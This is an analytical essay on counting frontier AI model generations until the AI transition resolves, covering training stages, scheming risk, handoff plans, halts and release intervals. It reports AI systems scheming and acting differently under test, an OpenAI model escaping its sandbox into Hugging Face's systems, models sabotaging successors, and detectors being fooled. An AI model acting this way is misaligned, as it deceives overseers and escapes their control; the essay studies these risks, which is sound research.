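# How Many Model Generations Remain Before the AI Transition Is Resolved

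## What counts as a model generation, and which generations are high-stakes?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep replacing their best models with better ones, and people loosely call each replacement a new generation. What counts as a generation matters more than it used to, because models now help build their replacements, and because some researchers think a model could come out of training with harmful aims that its developers neither intended nor noticed. If they are right, each new generation is another chance for that to happen.

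The AI transition is the passage from systems that humans can oversee and correct to a lasting state in which either far more capable systems exist or humanity has ruled them out. How many model generations remain before it ends depends partly on when that happens and partly on what counts as a generation. In one thirteen-month period, OpenAI went through seven generations by one reasonable count and perhaps two by another.

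### From pretraining to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and other data and trains a neural network to predict it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world and can continue almost any text, but the developer has not yet trained it to behave in a particular way. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote that the early stages of training gave its MAI-Thinking-1 model broad competence and knowledge without specifying how it should behave.

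The rest comes from post-training, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview. In his account, pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises applying what it knows to problems and the developer rewards success, and then by a last round that shapes behaviour and usability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the boundary between the stages is blurring but keeps the basic division, in which pretraining creates the abilities, many of them hard to predict, and later work draws them out.

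Companies usually use a finished model internally before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it in March 2023, as Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but an internal version had already produced new mathematical results by 1 August, according to the chronology in *GPT 6* (Thompson, 2026).

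### Alignment, and why tests can miss a bad motive

A model is aligned if it has the motives its developers intended, at least those that affect safety. Developers can shape these motives only indirectly, by rewarding outputs, and a reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the output. Suppose one model wants to help its users, while another wants something unrelated and has worked out that behaving well now will give it more influence later. If both give the same answers in training, they get the same rewards. Researchers call it scheming when a model pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain or keep influence.

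*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gave the fullest early account of why training might produce a schemer. Doing well in training may help a model gain power later, and power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Many goals would therefore lead a model to perform well as a pretence, while the goals that would lead it to perform equally well honestly are much more specific. If training settles on some goal that scores well, it could easily be a schemer's. Carlsmith also saw reasons for comfort. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to defect, which may reduce its performance. Training may also keep changing its goals however well it pretends, in which case the pretence achieves little. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, trained by the standard methods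 of 2023. This was a considered guess, and he expected the risk to rise with more powerful models.

Scheming is hard to test for because a scheming model has every reason to pass. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action, then tried them in more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models had also become more likely to notice that they were being tested, and when the researchers edited that realisation out of the models' written reasoning, covert behaviour rose. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised they were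 in a test.

The problem has not faded with newer models. In November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described an experiment with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait.

### Five ways of counting

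The most obvious unit is the named release. After GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and, thirteen months after GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra. Releases have public dates, so they are the unit to use for questions about timing, and a release is also when outsiders first get a proper look at a model. The names carry little information. About a month before Astra's launch, OpenAI had not decided whether to call it GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, according to a report in The Information that Thompson quotes. An earlier model, Orion, was supposed to succeed GPT-4o outright, but its gains disappointed and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, as The Decoder recounted in *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI noted in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it continually revises its models, so scores for an older model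 may come from a more recent snapshot than the one people first used.

Counting new base models tracks the underlying technology more closely. Releases on the same base share whatever it learned in pretraining, including its flaws, so five of them are hardly five independent chances for something to go wrong. But this count misses changes made after pretraining. OpenAI built o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, on GPT-4o, and they could do things that GPT-4o could not. Developers also do most of their work on a model's conduct in post-training, so two releases on one base could differ in their conduct, which is what matters here. A newer base also isn't necessarily bigger. GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

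A completed internal training run is, in principle, the best match for the worry. A model with hidden aims exists once training ends, whether or not anyone sells access to it, and a company may heavily use a model that the public never sees. But only the company can count its runs, and even it would need a rule for which ones to include. Small experimental runs should presumably not count. Paused runs are harder to classify. By Thompson's reckoning, OpenAI halted Astra's reinforcement learning on 14 August 2026 and resumed it on 28 August. That could be one run or two, and it is hard to see what would settle it.

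A generation can also be defined as a fixed rise in measured capability, regardless of how developers organise their work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 that August, GPT-5.2 Pro 155 in December and GPT-5.4 Pro nearly 159 in March 2026. The rise from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro amounts to one generation if the step is ten points and two if it is five. This unit works across companies and doesn't depend on model names. But someone has to choose the step, and small steps are hard to distinguish from noise, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153 to 157. Other measures are noisier. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was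 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

OpenAI would rather measure the base model itself, by its log-perplexity. For a test text of N tokens this is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it),

the average surprise of the model at each next token, so lower is better. OpenAI computes it on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 came in at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, those figures mean that the model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 37%, 40% and 47% (as a geometric mean). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which would be about one half. The numbers look small for what they seem to bring, and this is a difficulty with using them as a ruler. Nobody knows the floor, the value that no model could beat because the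 text is partly unpredictable, and close to the floor a tiny improvement may go with a large jump in ability. The measure also leaves out everything that a model gains from learning to reason.

The remaining unit is one turn of the loop in which AI improves AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains the loop in three steps: clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss makes a better model, and better models are better at having clever ideas. On this count, a generation is complete when a model has made a real contribution to its successor. This unit tracks how a hidden aim could spread, since a model could shape its successor only by helping to build it. The length of a turn also determines how fast progress can compound. But turns have no clear boundaries, and the first had no particular start date, because several models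 and people contribute at once and AI's share of the work grows gradually. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, while reporting "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" for its most recent models.

### The GPT-5 series: many releases, few bases

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*, added that each 5.x release in between applied new post-training to the same base model. If that is right, counting generations by base model instead of by name would exclude all five releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

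Only the claim that Spud is a new pretrain has first-hand support. Three weeks before the launch, Brockman told Kantrowitz that Spud was "a new base, as a new pretrain" and that about two years of research had gone into it. He did not say that it was the first new pretrain since GPT-4.5.

GPT-5.5 did have a new base, but OpenAI's own chart of log-perplexity suggests that the press claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5 may well be wrong. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That is consistent with many releases sharing one base, but the improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, two releases before GPT-5.5. Since the chart tracks pretraining, the better score at GPT-5.3 suggests that OpenAI had by then either trained a new base or pretrained an old one further. Measurement error is also possible.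 OpenAI acknowledges that it holds back only a little data for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord has wondered whether the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

It is less clear which of the later models had new bases. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, compared a Microsoft base model with what he called the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, which could be GPT-5.5's base under another name or a different one. When Stratechery asked whether Astra was a new pretrain, Brockman would not discuss its internals, but said it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A run of that size very probably produced a new base. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Between GPT-5 and Astra, OpenAI produced seven named releases and at least one new base, more likely two, and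 possibly others with GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6. The chart continues to GPT-6.2, which is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and to a stronger model that OpenAI has not released. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 uses Astra's base.

Defining a generation as a fixed drop in loss gives yet another result. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, despite all the named models in between. If Suleyman's comparison is fair, it then fell by roughly 0.09 in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. By this definition, the first half of 2026 contains a whole generation and the preceding three years contain almost none. That clearly understates the progress made in those years, which brought reasoning models.

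### Which generations are high-stakes

Most of these generations could not have done lasting damage even if they were badly misaligned. A high-stakes generation is one capable enough, and trusted with enough, that hidden misalignment in it could cause an irrecoverable loss of control or corrupt its successors. Three criteria help identify such generations: whether the model could cause irreversible harm, whether it helps build its successor, and whether people rely on its work where they cannot check it. A dangerous ability or a role in building the next model makes the stakes high mainly when people also rely on work they cannot check, because otherwise someone has a fair chance of catching the problem and retraining the model.

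Developers already ask something like the question about harm. OpenAI sorts its models by danger in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, with a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber abilities could reach the critical level. If a model reached that level, its developer would take the possibility of an irrecoverable loss of control seriously, though reaching it would not by itself show that the model could cause one.

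Whether humans can check a model's work can depend on what they are checking for. Brockman told Stratechery that a month before a deadline for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, a model had found some improvements to the design. The engineers knew from automated verification that the changes were correct but did not understand them, and they chose to spend the month collecting more improvements instead of reading the ones they had. When they did read them, they recognised ideas from their own list. They could check that the design met its specification but could not, in the time they gave themselves, check for anything the specification left out. Much of AI research lacks the unusually good verification that chip design has.

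A sufficiently able model may also reach things that nobody entrusted to it. In the same interview, Brockman discussed an incident earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A cheaper model released alongside a flagship has its own name but adds close to nothing to the count of high-stakes generations. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship, Sol, and the less expensive Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and biology, and found none of them High in AI self-improvement. A cheaper model may spread a given danger more widely, and more people will rely on it. But a company that has Sol has little reason to give Luna the hardest parts of building the next model. If a cheaper model also inherits most of its training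 from the flagship, any flaw in it is probably in the flagship too.

An unreleased internal model doesn't appear in a list of releases, but it may be the strongest system in existence, and the people building its successor use it. The version of Astra that was producing new mathematics in the summer of 2026 remained internal for at least a month. Such a model can start to matter before any outsider has tested it. Counting releases to estimate how often a misaligned model could do lasting harm will therefore miss some of the most important cases.

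A model that a company uses throughout its research can count as high-stakes even if it can't directly cause a catastrophe, because it helps build its successor and a growing share of its work passes without a person having understood it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, a figure that METR discussed in July 2026. If people spend no more time on review than before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention. Automated tests and AI reviewers make up some of the difference, but an AI reviewer helps less if it shares hidden aims with the model that wrote the code.

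By that standard, the first high-stakes generation may already have passed. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that deployed models had little opportunity to scheme in ways that would do significant harm. Fourteen months later, METR published a study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. The doubling is clearest when models that Anthropic had not released are included. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the results to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

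Others see much less progress in the same months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that on real, messy work AI manages far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. His evidence includes hardly anything from Anthropic, while METR's study is about Anthropic alone, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A company could also move twice as fast with agents that fail at most long tasks, provided they do many short ones cheaply. Naam's point still matters for the stakes, because an agent that can complete only short tasks unaided would find it harder to sustain a long, careful sabotage of its successor than one that runs a whole project.

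The rest of the disagreement is about what "corrupting a successor" would take. If it means planting a particular hidden goal in the next model, it requires planning abilities that nobody has demonstrated, and the first high-stakes generation is still in the future. A model would need far less ability to do subtly worse work on safety than on everything else, in places where nobody looks closely. If that is enough, the first high-stakes generation could reasonably be dated to 2026. The definition allows either reading. I think the lower bar is the better one to use, because this kind of corruption could happen without anyone noticing at the time.

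## When would the AI transition count as resolved?

If the first high-stakes generation arrived in 2026, the count has already started. It ends when the transition is resolved, meaning that later generations no longer add appreciably to the risk, whether the outcome is good or bad. That could happen in four ways. Researchers could find a method that aligns systems of any capability. Humans could hand the remaining work to trustworthy AI systems. Governments could permanently halt or cap development. Or humans could permanently lose control, in which case later generations can hardly make things worse.

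### What solving alignment would take

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines a solution in terms of two goals. The first is safety, which he defines as avoiding a loss of control, where AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, which is AI far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. Someone has solved the problem if they have achieved both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their best work.

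Carlsmith describes other ways not to fail. We avoid the problem if we never build superintelligent agents, and so far we have not built any. We handle it if we build them but can safely use them only for restricted work, such as mathematics. Narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds might still supply most of the benefits.

Carlsmith's definition of a solution is weaker than it sounds, because a developer could meet it with the least capable system that counts as superintelligent and have no idea how to align the next one. He deliberately leaves out "safety at all scales", the ability to continue safely to the most powerful agents possible. He thinks humans shouldn't try to plan for those now, because a safe superintelligence would be much better at it, and if it couldn't find a safe way to go further, humans wouldn't have found one either. His definition doesn't guarantee safety in the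 near term either, since one company could solve the problem while a rogue system built by another was already loose.

So solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense doesn't by itself resolve the transition, though it gives humanity very good help with the generations that follow. To resolve it, an alignment method would have to work on whatever anyone builds next, and every developer would have to use it. Researchers can't test the method on systems that don't exist yet, so they would also need an explanation of why it keeps working as capability grows. Whether every developer uses the method depends largely on how many extra resources it takes. If it takes few, a leading developer can give it away and expect competitors to adopt it. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible AI company with a small lead, says that if the method takes many, the leader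 would have to outrun its competitors or stop them by regulation or sabotage.

### Clymer's earlier end point

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people in his job should aim for the earlier goal of safely replacing themselves, which he called "passing the buck" to AI. The handoff has happened once AI agents do most of a company's AI software research and human oversight has little effect on safety, even if nobody decided on it. Clymer imagined agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. A person might still approve each deployment but would not know if the agents were making up safety results.

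In Clymer's view, passing the buck improves safety if two conditions hold. The AI agents must be more capable than the humans they replace at everything the work requires, including anticipating threats and noticing where they might be wrong. They must also be more trustworthy, which means that their behaviour in tests must be a good guide to their later behaviour in every way that matters for safety. Because both conditions compare the agents with human overseers, who leak secrets and make mistakes, the agents could meet both and still be quite dangerous.

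Capability is the easier condition to check. A developer can question the agents, work alongside them for months, and set them long problems whose answers it already knows. For example, it could leave a year of safety research out of the training data and see whether the agents rediscover the results. For trust, Clymer would combine several arguments:

- The agents are roughly aligned, and will keep checking one another so that they stay that way.
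- Even if they are not, automated monitoring makes it hard for enough of them to misbehave at once.
- Other AI agents, under close human supervision, have already done so much research on whether to hand over that more human work would add little.
- The agents have incentives to behave, such as a promised share of the proceeds.

He conceded that the monitoring argument is fragile, and would much rather rely on alignment.

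Clymer's end point comes earlier because it doesn't require anyone to have built a superintelligence. If *h* is the first generation fit to take over safety research and *s* is the first superintelligent one, nobody can meet Carlsmith's definition before *s*, since it includes having built superintelligent agents. Humans can hand over safety research at *h*, leaving the AI systems responsible for the *s − h* generations in between. Clymer prefers this order because weaker systems are easier to evaluate and may work fast enough to finish the research. At ten times human speed, they would do five years of research in six months.

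Others have drawn up similar plans. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing off to systems no more capable than top human experts, though perhaps more than 30 times as fast, because more capable systems are more likely to be schemers and harder to oversee. The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* uses "Min-H" for the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. In its plan, the leading developer would by default stop at that level, use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy, and hand off with a little of the lead left.

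### The generations after a handoff

One objection is that somebody still has to train the *s − h* generations, any of them could turn out misaligned, and humans will be less able to notice. Redwood Research expects the AI systems in charge to align their own successors while dealing with rival projects, buying time, and deciding how fast to proceed. It hopes that they will start out in a "Basin of Good Deference", not necessarily perfect, but good enough that each generation makes the next more aligned and wiser. It puts the chance of success after a good start at over 90%, with a question mark, given perhaps a month's lead over competitors. But the post containing that estimate mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. In the roadmap, which includes the stages before handoff and assumes that resources for safety are scarce, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably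 the most likely outcome of the plan.

Clymer replies that by the time humans became obsolete, human researchers would have dealt with most of the risk that they could do anything about, though he doesn't claim that everything would be fine afterward. This is a good reason for them to concentrate on the handoff, but it doesn't justify leaving later generations out of an estimate of the total risk, which includes catastrophes that humans could not have prevented. Even as advice it needs a qualification, because humans choose when to hand off and how much lead to leave, and those choices affect how later generations turn out.

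Handoff therefore ends the count of generations that humans must get right, but it ends the count of generations that could ruin everything only if something like the basin exists and the first systems are in it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that the AI systems might even return decisions to people, if they find that they can't make themselves trustworthy at higher capabilities or notice misaligned values spreading among them. The post recommends keeping human institutions intact for that reason.

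### Whether humans should hand off at all

So far, handoff has mostly meant handing over technical work and the strategy around it. Some people want to hand over much more. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust, which means relying on AI systems not to betray us when they could, from handing over decisions, which means letting them decide things for themselves. A government could hand over a lot of trust but few decisions if it let AI automate research and run parts of the military while still giving all the orders. The risk from hidden misalignment depends on trust, because a scheming AI in that position could do enormous damage without formal authority to decide anything.

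In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the most ambitious case for handing over decisions. The blogger argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, as well as smarter and faster, and that nearly every society so far has made terrible moral mistakes. If future populations consist mostly of digital minds, a mistake about how to treat them could be worse than all the earlier ones. Before handing over most important decisions, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in their preferences, intelligent enough for the job, and successful at running smaller things such as companies. A compromise could leave humans in charge of the solar system.

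*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people who use AI to help them decide should commit in advance to following its advice, because they tend to mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore the advice when it would help most. This worry about human judgement is reasonable, but it concerns advice that would in fact help. Committing to follow a scheming AI's advice would make matters worse.

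Carlsmith has the more modest hope that people will still try to understand and shape their situation, with superintelligent AI as an honest and very capable assistant. Perhaps they should eventually hand everything over, but he wants them to have that help before they decide. Redwood Research would likewise leave long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, to humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* adds that we are too uncertain about the nature of ethics to bet the universe on one theory of it.

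Bentham's Bulldog proposes that AI systems should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise find a fair compromise between human values. But people would have to rely on the systems to determine whether such truths exist, so they would first need to know that the systems were good philosophers. That is hard to check when philosophers themselves disagree. Replying to comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a plan for slowing AI development, one of its authors agreed that philosophical competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not arise by default.

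The moral dispute affects the count less than it might seem to, because people could hand over alignment research at generation *h* and keep the large decisions for themselves, or at least try to. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* questions how much it would mean for a president to make every decision personally if every briefing came from an AI. Refusing to hand over the technical work would change the count much more, because humans would then have to either stop building new generations or keep aligning them themselves, with oversight that weakens as the systems improve.

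### Halts, caps and permanent loss

Halting AI development would end the count of model generations even if nobody had solved alignment, but only if the halt lasted. Most proposals are for a temporary one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would delay superintelligence until people could develop it safely, and accepts that the United States would lose its lead. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt, proposes in its *Summary* to build an "off switch" first, meaning the ability to monitor and restrict frontier development. Governments could want this ability even if they disagreed about using it. A disaster might then persuade them to agree on a short pause.

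AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. One of them said in the discussion of the plan that, by the end, people should mostly be handing off to AI. The plan therefore still ends in a handoff, but the delay would give people years to study systems of roughly human ability, which might make the handoff much safer.

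A temporary halt could also make the remaining generations more dangerous. One variant of the plan freezes AI capabilities while chip factories continue to expand slowly. A commenter objected that if the freeze ever ended, developers would have far more computing power and progress would be much faster. There might then be fewer generations after the halt, with larger jumps between them.

The level of a cap also matters. If it were low enough, developers could keep releasing models below it and add little to the risk. But if the first high-stakes generation has already arrived, a cap at today's level would leave it in use, and the world would still depend on that generation's honesty even though no new high-stakes generations would follow.

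The remaining way for the count to end is permanent loss of control. Carlsmith includes both a single coordinated takeover and a case in which many systems with different aims go rogue separately, keep competing with one another, and together end up with all the power. He excludes voluntary transfers, so a world in which humans freely gave everything to AI would not qualify, however badly it went, unless the AI systems then sought power that nobody meant them to have. The generation that seizes control may not be the one that made the loss inevitable, because an earlier model could have corrupted its successors several generations before anyone saw anything wrong.

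### Telling a real end from a false one

Schemers try to pass tests, so a run of them could look just like a run of safe generations. A pass is strong evidence against scheming only if a schemer would be much less likely to pass than an honest model. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model is scheming, which was Carlsmith's rough figure in 2023, and that an honest model passes some test 99% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of scheming to about 24% if a schemer passes 95% of the time, or to about 14% if a schemer passes half the time. Repeating the easier test on every new generation doesn't help much if the same pretence works each time.

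The most informative test would be to give a model a real chance to take over and see whether it declined. Carlsmith explains in a later essay that nobody can run this test safely, because there is no second attempt if the model accepts. Developers have to infer what a model would do with dangerous options from what it does with safe ones, and each large jump in the options available to it is a new gamble. Getting the first jump right would be real evidence that the method works. But a scheming model might also pass up the first opportunity if it expected a better one.

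Developers can still look for evidence that a scheming model would find harder to fake. They can test a model in far more safe situations than anyone could try on a person, and track how its behaviour changes as they alter its training. They can try to read its reasoning from its internal workings. They can also plant sabotage in the records of AI research and measure how much of it their monitors catch. If the monitors find nearly all the planted sabotage and nothing else, that is some evidence that the records contain little real sabotage. The evidence is weaker if real sabotage would look different from the planted kind.

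How developers use a warning sign matters as much as having one. If they train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may have made it honest or taught it to fool the detector. Critics of Clymer's plan thought this was close to the central difficulty, since a developer can't easily tell which has happened. One suggested remedy is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to compare training methods, discarding any that produce schemers. This should preserve more of the detector's value, although a developer who tried enough methods could still select one that produces schemers the detector misses.

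All of this gets harder as people check less of the work, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that damage to the development process could be hard to undo. It is harder still for outsiders, because the companies own the records and the models. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project's plan would change that by making frontier training centres publish their methods and alignment techniques.

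A decision to hand off work to AI is not good evidence that the transition is over. Kokotajlo's post describes leaders who approve automated research even though everything they know is compatible with scheming. A commenter on the post thinks handing over trust could be right despite a serious chance of scheming, if the alternatives were worse. A company in a close race might reasonably agree, and its decision would then reflect how bad its alternatives were more than how safe its models were. It would be better evidence if researchers tested successive generations with several different methods, each known to catch schemers, found none, and could explain why the training doesn't produce them.

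| End point | Last generation to count | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| A method that aligns systems of any capability | The last one before every frontier developer adopts the method | Anyone who can follow the explanation of why it works at every scale; tests alone would not settle it |
| Alignment solved in Carlsmith's sense | Not fixed: the first safe superintelligence can help with its successors, but they still count | Its developer, if the evidence can rule out scheming |
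| Handoff, counting only risk that humans can reduce | The generation that takes over the work | The developer, if the handoff is deliberate; a gradual one may have no clear date |
| Handoff, counting all risk | The last one before successors reliably stay aligned | Possibly only the AI systems themselves, whose word is what is in doubt |
| Lasting halt or cap | The last high-stakes generation before the halt, for as long as it stays in use | Inspectors, unless there are secret projects; nobody could be sure that it would last |
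| Permanent loss of control | The one that made the loss irreversible, perhaps well before the takeover | The AI systems responsible, and any surviving humans afterwards |

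## How many generations fit before the forecast dates?

Nobody knows when the transition will end. But several people have published dates for events that might end it or come close, and the release dates of past models are public, so a first estimate of the generations left takes only division. If *T* is the time remaining and *Δ* is the interval between generations, then

N = T / Δ.

The alternative is to divide capability. If *C* is the capability of today's best model on some scale, *C\** is the capability at which the count ends, and *g* is the gain from one generation to the next, then

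N = (C\* − C) / g.

Dividing time requires a believable end date and a constant interval between generations. It also treats the date as fixed however quickly generations arrive, so faster releases mean more of them. That is reasonable for a treaty deadline but strange for superintelligence, which better models would bring closer. Dividing capability handles this better, because if developers go through the same steps twice as fast, the number of steps stays the same and the end comes sooner. But it requires a value for *C\**, and nobody knows what score on any present scale corresponds to the end of the transition. It also requires each generation to gain about as much capability as the last.

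The two methods agree if g = rΔ, where *r* is the rate at which capability rises. At 14 points a year, a company with a release every 51 days should gain about two points per release. If it starts releasing every 26 days while its technology improves at the same rate, each release gains about one point, so the number of generations doubles without any additional progress.

### How often new models arrive

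Sullivan (2026), in the magazine Fast Company, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. The time between wholly new flagships, excluding cheaper or repackaged versions of existing ones, hardly changed at either company.

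These averages come from very few releases. OpenAI's 51 days is the average of the last three gaps before the count: GPT-5.6 came 77 days after GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna came 19 days after Astra. Without Sol and Luna, the average is over 66 days. There is a case for leaving them out because, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, OpenAI trained them with methods similar to Astra's and sold them for up to half the price of their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

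Anthropic's releases have accelerated, but the Opus line on its own shows no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, gaps of 57 and 60 days. The two gaps before those were 70 and 42 days. The change came in June, when Anthropic began selling a second, more capable line, Fable, whose releases have been 84 and 69 days apart. With two lines, Anthropic releases a new flagship more often even if neither line speeds up.

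The autumn releases also make the summer's pace look less like a trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5. OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol the same month, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed them in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If that pair counts as one release, Anthropic had released nine flagships in the year by 5 December, or one every 38 days on average, and OpenAI had released seven, or one every 48 days.

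Pooling companies makes the interval between flagship releases much shorter. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, combined the 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI with at least 28 from ten Chinese companies and found a new one about every six days. Yet each of those Chinese companies averaged only one every 95 days. The article also quotes a prediction by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that new models would arrive daily by early 2027. When he made it, Anthropic and OpenAI together had averaged one every 19 days for the year, and by December the average was one every 21 days.

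*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found a longer acceleration across the major labs combined, which released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in 2026. If the trend continued, they would release one a day by 2029, though Segreto warns that this extrapolation can mislead.

A pooled count of models across companies is useful for estimating how often someone trains a model that might be dangerous, but not how many times a flaw could pass from one model to the next, because a model mostly helps to build its own company's successor. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI launched Astra two days later, according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*, but neither model is a successor to the other.

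Google's record in mid-2026 is an extreme case of the same difficulty. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that the company had still not released a new flagship. Google went through either four generations or none in those 106 days, depending on whether its cheaper Flash models count. The company had begun to cite the pace of Flash releases as a sign of its progress in getting AI to improve AI.

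Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that AI labs time releases to hold market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook added that before going public, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to show that their spending could produce repeated successes, not just one. That gives them a reason to release often, regardless of how fast their research is progressing.

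One way to filter out minor releases is to count only those that take the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median time in first place was about seven weeks, which is close to OpenAI's release interval. However, this count combines releases from different companies, and a new leader may score only a fraction of a point higher than the old one.

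### How much each release adds

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that had the top score on its index at release. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the line has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On 12 November 2026 the line stood at 168, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model ran from 164.5 to 174.1. That week Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter, at the top of the interval and five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

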